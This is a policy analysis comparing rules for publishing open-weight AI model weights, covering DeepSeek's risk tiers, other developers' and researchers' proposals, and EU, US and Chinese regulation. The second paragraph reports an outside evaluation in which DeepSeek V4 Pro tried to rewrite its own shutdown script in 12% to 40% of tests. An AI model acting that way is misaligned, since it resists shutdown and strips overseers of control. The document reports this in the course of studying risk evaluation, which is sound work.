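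DeepSeek tests each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. In each area, it asks what the model can do, whether the model tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If DeepSeek plans to publish the weights, it repeats the tests with the service's safeguards switched off (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*).

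An outside evaluation from the previous week shows why the second round of tests matters. DeepSeek had commissioned Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, to test a version of V4 Pro. In one test, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with DeepSeek's filters on and 40% of the time without them, ChinaTechNews reports. DeepSeek paid a fee agreed in advance and could not revise or veto the findings, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026).

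Switching off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place, and outsiders can remove those. It is therefore still a weaker test than the one for gpt-oss, in which OpenAI trained the model to be as dangerous as possible. Tse and colleagues consider hostile fine-tuning a necessary test before anyone publishes weights near the frontier.

DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers.

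| Tier | Ability in one risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | As for L2, and the analysis must show a margin of safety |

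DeepSeek's red lines are levels of risk that it will not accept from any release, whatever its rivals have published. It took them from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. For an L2 model, DeepSeek must also favour safeguards that keep working after release, and must consider releasing the model in stages, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out that DeepSeek grades a model in each area separately, regardless of its overall ranking. A model that is mediocre at most tasks but matches the best closed models at hacking would therefore be L3 for hacking. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous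 ability. Removing the ability is the least reliable of these options, judging by how much hacking skill Kimi K3.1 Pro kept.

DeepSeek's internal ethics committee, which has at least seven people, must approve any L2 or L3 release. Its members come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it may invite outside experts. DeepSeek promises to keep its safety evaluators organisationally separate from the staff who manage releases, but people with a commercial interest in a launch can still sit on the committee. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will keep such voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with business.

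Outsiders will find an L3 decision especially hard to check, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis. It has promised to record the margin of safety internally, and it will publish a summary of the test results and its reasons for each release.

DeepSeek also counts its licence terms among its safeguards, but it has released most of its weights under the MIT licence, which does not restrict how people use them. Use restrictions are also hard to enforce. Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's Llama models even though Meta's licence prohibited it.

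On 4 December, the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the policy had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. Guancha printed screenshots of the page from both days and worked from copies others had saved, but it had no explanation from the company. ChinaTechNews described the policy a day later without mentioning the removal. DeepSeek may have posted the document too early, may be revising it or may have changed its mind. The document is evidence of what DeepSeek intended on 3 December, but it is unclear whether the company considers itself bound by it.

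### Measuring a model against its rivals

Because the tiers depend on other companies' releases, a model can drop to a lower tier without changing. Suppose that in October 2026 DeepSeek had a model slightly worse at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro but better than any model people could download. That model would have been L2. After Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, DeepSeek could have treated its model as L1 and published it without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval.

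This marginal-risk reasoning is sensible but incomplete, because a model's usefulness to attackers depends on more than its ability. Thinking Machines considered it "important but not sufficient" that its Inkling models did not advance the frontier of dangerous ability. It also asked whether the models' low barriers to use, ability to handle images and sound, or ease of customisation would make existing dangers easier to exploit.

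Price matters too, and AISI found large cost differences between open models in its network tests. A model slightly weaker than the best public one but far cheaper to run could increase the number of attacks, yet DeepSeek's comparison of abilities would place it in L1.

The strictest tier may not hold a model back for long, because the leading closed developers release new models so often. If their next model is better in the relevant area, a DeepSeek model that had just matched the frontier drops from L3 to L2. Marginal risk is a weaker justification for this change, because nobody can download the new closed model.

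Withholding by closed developers has the opposite effect, because DeepSeek compares its models with closed ones that customers can reach through an API or similar service. If Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models internal, the closed models in that comparison improve more slowly, and DeepSeek's models reach L3 sooner.

### Many small steps

Small marginal risks can add up quickly because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the best public model lets an amateur succeed in 1% of attempts at some attack, and every developer agrees to publish a new model only if it raises the current rate by no more than a tenth. If each new model uses the full allowance, the success rate after n releases is 1% × 1.1^n.

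| Releases | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 2.1% |
| 16 | 4.6% |
| 24 | 9.8% |

After 24 releases, the attack succeeds almost ten times as often, although no developer has broken the rule. Six companies that each release four models a year would reach that number in one year. Every company could truthfully argue that withholding its own model would have made little difference, since the previously released model was nearly as dangerous. No company can solve this problem alone by applying the marginal test more carefully.

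The usual reply is that developers should also have an absolute limit. If they agree never to publish a model that raises the success rate above 5%, they can make 16 releases but not the 17th, which would bring the rate to 5.05%. DeepSeek includes this protection in its policy by comparing L2 and L3 models with fixed red lines and recording each model's marginal and cumulative contributions to a risk.

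However, an absolute limit depends on accurate measurement. If the true success rate is twice what the developers measure, they will cross the 5% limit at the tenth release without noticing. To guard against an error of that size, they would have to stop at a measured rate of 2.5%, after nine releases instead of 16. DeepSeek's margin of safety is meant for this kind of uncertainty, but the company has not said how large the margin must be.

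The tiers also leave a gap, because the red line restrains developers only until one of them publishes a model that crosses it. Suppose a less cautious rival publishes a model with a success rate of 8%, and DeepSeek has one at 7%. DeepSeek's model is above the 5% red line, but it is weaker than the best public model, so it is L1 and does not need a red-line analysis. DeepSeek could reasonably say that withholding it would now achieve little.

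A fixed limit can also be too strict. Tse and colleagues argue that the acceptable level of ability depends on how well society can withstand an attack. In the example, if better defences halved every model's success rate, developers could make 24 releases before reaching the same 5% limit. A delay that produced such defences would reduce the danger as well as postpone it, and would give developers a measurable reason to end the delay.

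### Stages, institutes and zones

Thinking Machines makes release depend on the state of defences against attacks as well as on the model, so a model that is too dangerous to publish today could become safe to publish later without any change to its weights. The company would widen access when organisations can patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress, and when researchers have developed better defensive tools. At each step it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

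Thinking Machines itself decides when the evidence is good enough. For Inkling, it took advice from four outside organisations, which tested the model for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, help with weapons and hacking, and behaviour that could escape human control. But Inkling was an easy case because it performed much like other open-weight models in the company's own tests. Thinking Machines has not set a measure of readiness, such as how many systems must be patched first, so it is hard to predict what the rule would require of a frontier model. If a rival publishes an equally capable model first, the comparison favours release more, much as it does under DeepSeek's tiers.

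Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that government AI safety institutes, rather than companies, set the thresholds and publish the test methods, with help from specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry. Most models would stay open. If a model exceeded the thresholds but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, as happens with the medical records in UK Biobank. Others could work with it in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not give them the weights.

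The sandbox is the safer of these options for a very dangerous model, because checking researchers' credentials would not prevent a leak like LLaMA's. Özcan and colleagues admit that some models may never be safe enough to open.

Outside experts might not agree on a threshold either. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Both concluded that making such a weapon still took considerable expertise. But the National Academies focused on specialised design tools and found that these tools could not create a pandemic pathogen on their own, while RAND examined general language models and warned that these models were approaching expert-level knowledge. A regulator might keep monitoring after reading only the first report but intervene after reading only the second.

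The proposal is also meant to stop one company from publishing what another withholds. In 2025 Anthropic flagged a possible weapons risk from its closed model Claude Opus 4, while DeepSeek published an update to R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison shows that one company's caution does little to ensure another's. It does not establish that R1 was as dangerous, because general benchmarks are a poor measure of help with weapons. Özcan and colleagues proposed solving this with common international standards, but they expected these to take time, and the existing institutes had different priorities.

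Tse and colleagues' framework of November 2026, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, leaves the decision with developers but gives them more instructions. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A model is green only if the risk is broadly acceptable both for the published model and for versions outsiders might make by fine-tuning it. Developers can release a green model's weights in full. They should restrict access to a yellow model or release it in stages, and they should suspend the release of a red model and evaluate it again.

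The framework sets lower thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, since developers cannot supervise how open-weight models are used. It also recommends more outside scrutiny as a model approaches the capabilities of the most advanced closed models. If a model would surpass them, the developer should arrange a third-party audit, while a model well below them needs only simplified tests.

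Tse and colleagues recognise the problem of small steps and tell developers to check regularly whether the accumulated trend has "shifted the appropriate threshold for release". They do not say whether the threshold should rise or fall. A developer worried about total risk could lower it, while one watching its rivals could raise it, arguing that the ability is already public. If a released model later turns out to be red, the framework depends on other parties, such as the websites that host models, to limit the harm.

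Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 is the framework's main example of a staged release, but it took place three months earlier, so it does not test the rules. Concordia AI helped write the red lines that DeepSeek uses, and DeepSeek paid it to test V4 Pro. That does not make its findings wrong, and the 40% result was unfavourable to DeepSeek. Still, a developer would be more accountable if different organisations wrote the standard and carried out the tests.

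### Europe has duties but no licence

Unlike these voluntary schemes, the European Union's AI Act is law. It applies to developers anywhere that put a general-purpose model on the EU market. Most open models are exempt from some of its documentation rules, but those with "systemic risk" are not. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, roughly 30 times as many as GPT-3's training did.

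The developer of such a model must evaluate it, test it against hostile use, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help developers comply. Someone who modifies an open model can also take on duties if the changes significantly affect the model's abilities or risks.

European law's threshold for training compute does not rise when a rival publishes a stronger model, so a model that DeepSeek classed as L1 could still count as a systemic risk. But compute is a crude measure of danger, because a model trained with less of it may still be good at hacking, and a larger model may have no dangerous specialty.

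A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet the threshold, but it doesn't need the Commission's permission to publish. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. A withdrawal order would not affect copies people had already downloaded, so the law can do little about open models unless it influences the developer before release.

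### Washington's narrow powers

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict the publication of model weights for the time being. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions. The NTIA wanted officials to collect and evaluate evidence so that they could act if the danger increased.

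President Biden had commissioned that report in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Earlier that month, Biden's Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) notes that the government withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect and had not replaced it by August 2026. The paper concludes that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights once they are published.

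The exemption meant that a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to use weights it had already published. The encryption controls of the 1990s had left a similar loophole for PGP's printed code.

In June 2026, a US government order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, showing that the government can act quickly against hosted models. It had no comparable way to stop people using Kimi K3 after Moonshot published the weights the following month. American officials can therefore restrain a cautious developer that keeps control of its model more easily than one that has published its weights.

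By July 2026 the discussion in Washington had turned to where open models came from. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They recommended barring such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and developing American alternatives, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Congress has not made these recommendations law.

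The chairs' proposals might reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers and the danger of hidden flaws in their models. They would do little about misuse, because criminals can download the models without a federal contract. A broad ban could hurt defenders such as Hugging Face's engineers, who relied on GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack on their company.

### Beijing's drafts and signals

China has regulated generative AI services under interim measures since 2023. Özcan and colleagues say these measures deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with the dangers of very capable models. The government has not adopted a general rule on which weights a developer may publish.

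China proposed export controls in October 2026 that would cover AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities, but they are still a draft. Their effect on open models would depend partly on whether posting weights on a website that foreigners can reach counts as exporting them. If it does, a developer might need permission to publish a model that is good at hacking. If it doesn't, China's rule, like the American one, would treat sending a model to one customer differently from giving it to everyone.

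Chinese scholars have proposed going further. At a meeting organised by China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control. Developers would register basic open-source technology, put frontier technology through a security assessment and export controls, and in principle keep closed any technology central to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, would forbid the publication of any weights that people could use to make chemical or biological weapons or to find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, this rule would prohibit releasing the weights of most good programming models, because programming and hacking skills overlap heavily.

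China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report that Cheung and Wang cite. Shen (2026) quotes the technology policy researcher Mark Witzke, who thinks China may decide that models with Mythos's abilities are too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Beijing does not need a new law to stop a Chinese company from releasing weights. He therefore infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. This inference is reasonable, but it does not cover K3.1 Pro, which came out after he wrote and was considerably better at hacking than those models. Its release suggests that Beijing was willing to tolerate at least that much hacking ability, or that officials had not yet worked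 out how to respond.

China also has strong reasons to keep models open. Its developers have much less computing power than American ones, and publishing weights lets customers run the models on their own machines. Z.ai's head of product said that Americans would not trust a Chinese company's API. Open weights also let Chinese government offices, banks and the military use a model offline, without depending on a supplier that could cut them off.

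A senior engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang another argument, that publishing weights changes little for Chinese security. He thought that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale, and that the United States, which has it, already has better models. The argument is more convincing about states than about criminals, since a criminal with a few targets would not need to run a model on a national scale.

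### Other developers, tasks and an end point

A release rule can protect people for longer if it also binds rival developers. Delaying release is more useful if someone has specific work to do in the meantime. Outsiders can better hold the developer accountable if they know what would end the delay.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Does it cover other developers? | What must happen during the delay? | When does withholding end? |
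|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's policy; unclear whether in effect | No | DeepSeek tests the model and adds safeguards | When the committee approves, or a rival's release makes the model L1 |
| Thinking Machines; company proposal | No | Defenders patch systems and develop tools | When the company judges that defences are ready |
| Özcan and colleagues; proposal | Yes, if governments adopt it | Institutes set thresholds and developers build safeguards | When the developer demonstrates safety, possibly never |
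| Tse and colleagues; voluntary framework | Only those that adopt it | Developers reduce the risk and selected outsiders test the model | When a new evaluation permits it |
| EU AI Act; law | Yes, on the EU market | Developers evaluate, test and secure the model | No rule |
| US House chairs' report; recommendations | No limit on publishing | Nothing | Not applicable |
| Chen's tiers in China; academic proposal | Yes, in China | Developers of frontier technology undergo a security assessment | After approval, but in principle never for the most sensitive models |

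Thinking Machines comes closest to using the delay to strengthen defences, but it cannot make hospitals or software maintainers do that work. The EU can compel developers to do their share of it, but the AI Act does not make the release date depend on whether anyone else has prepared. None of these rules uses a figure that outsiders could check, such as the share of reported software flaws that maintainers have patched.

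DeepSeek's rule has the clearest end point, but a rival can bring it about before anybody has patched anything.
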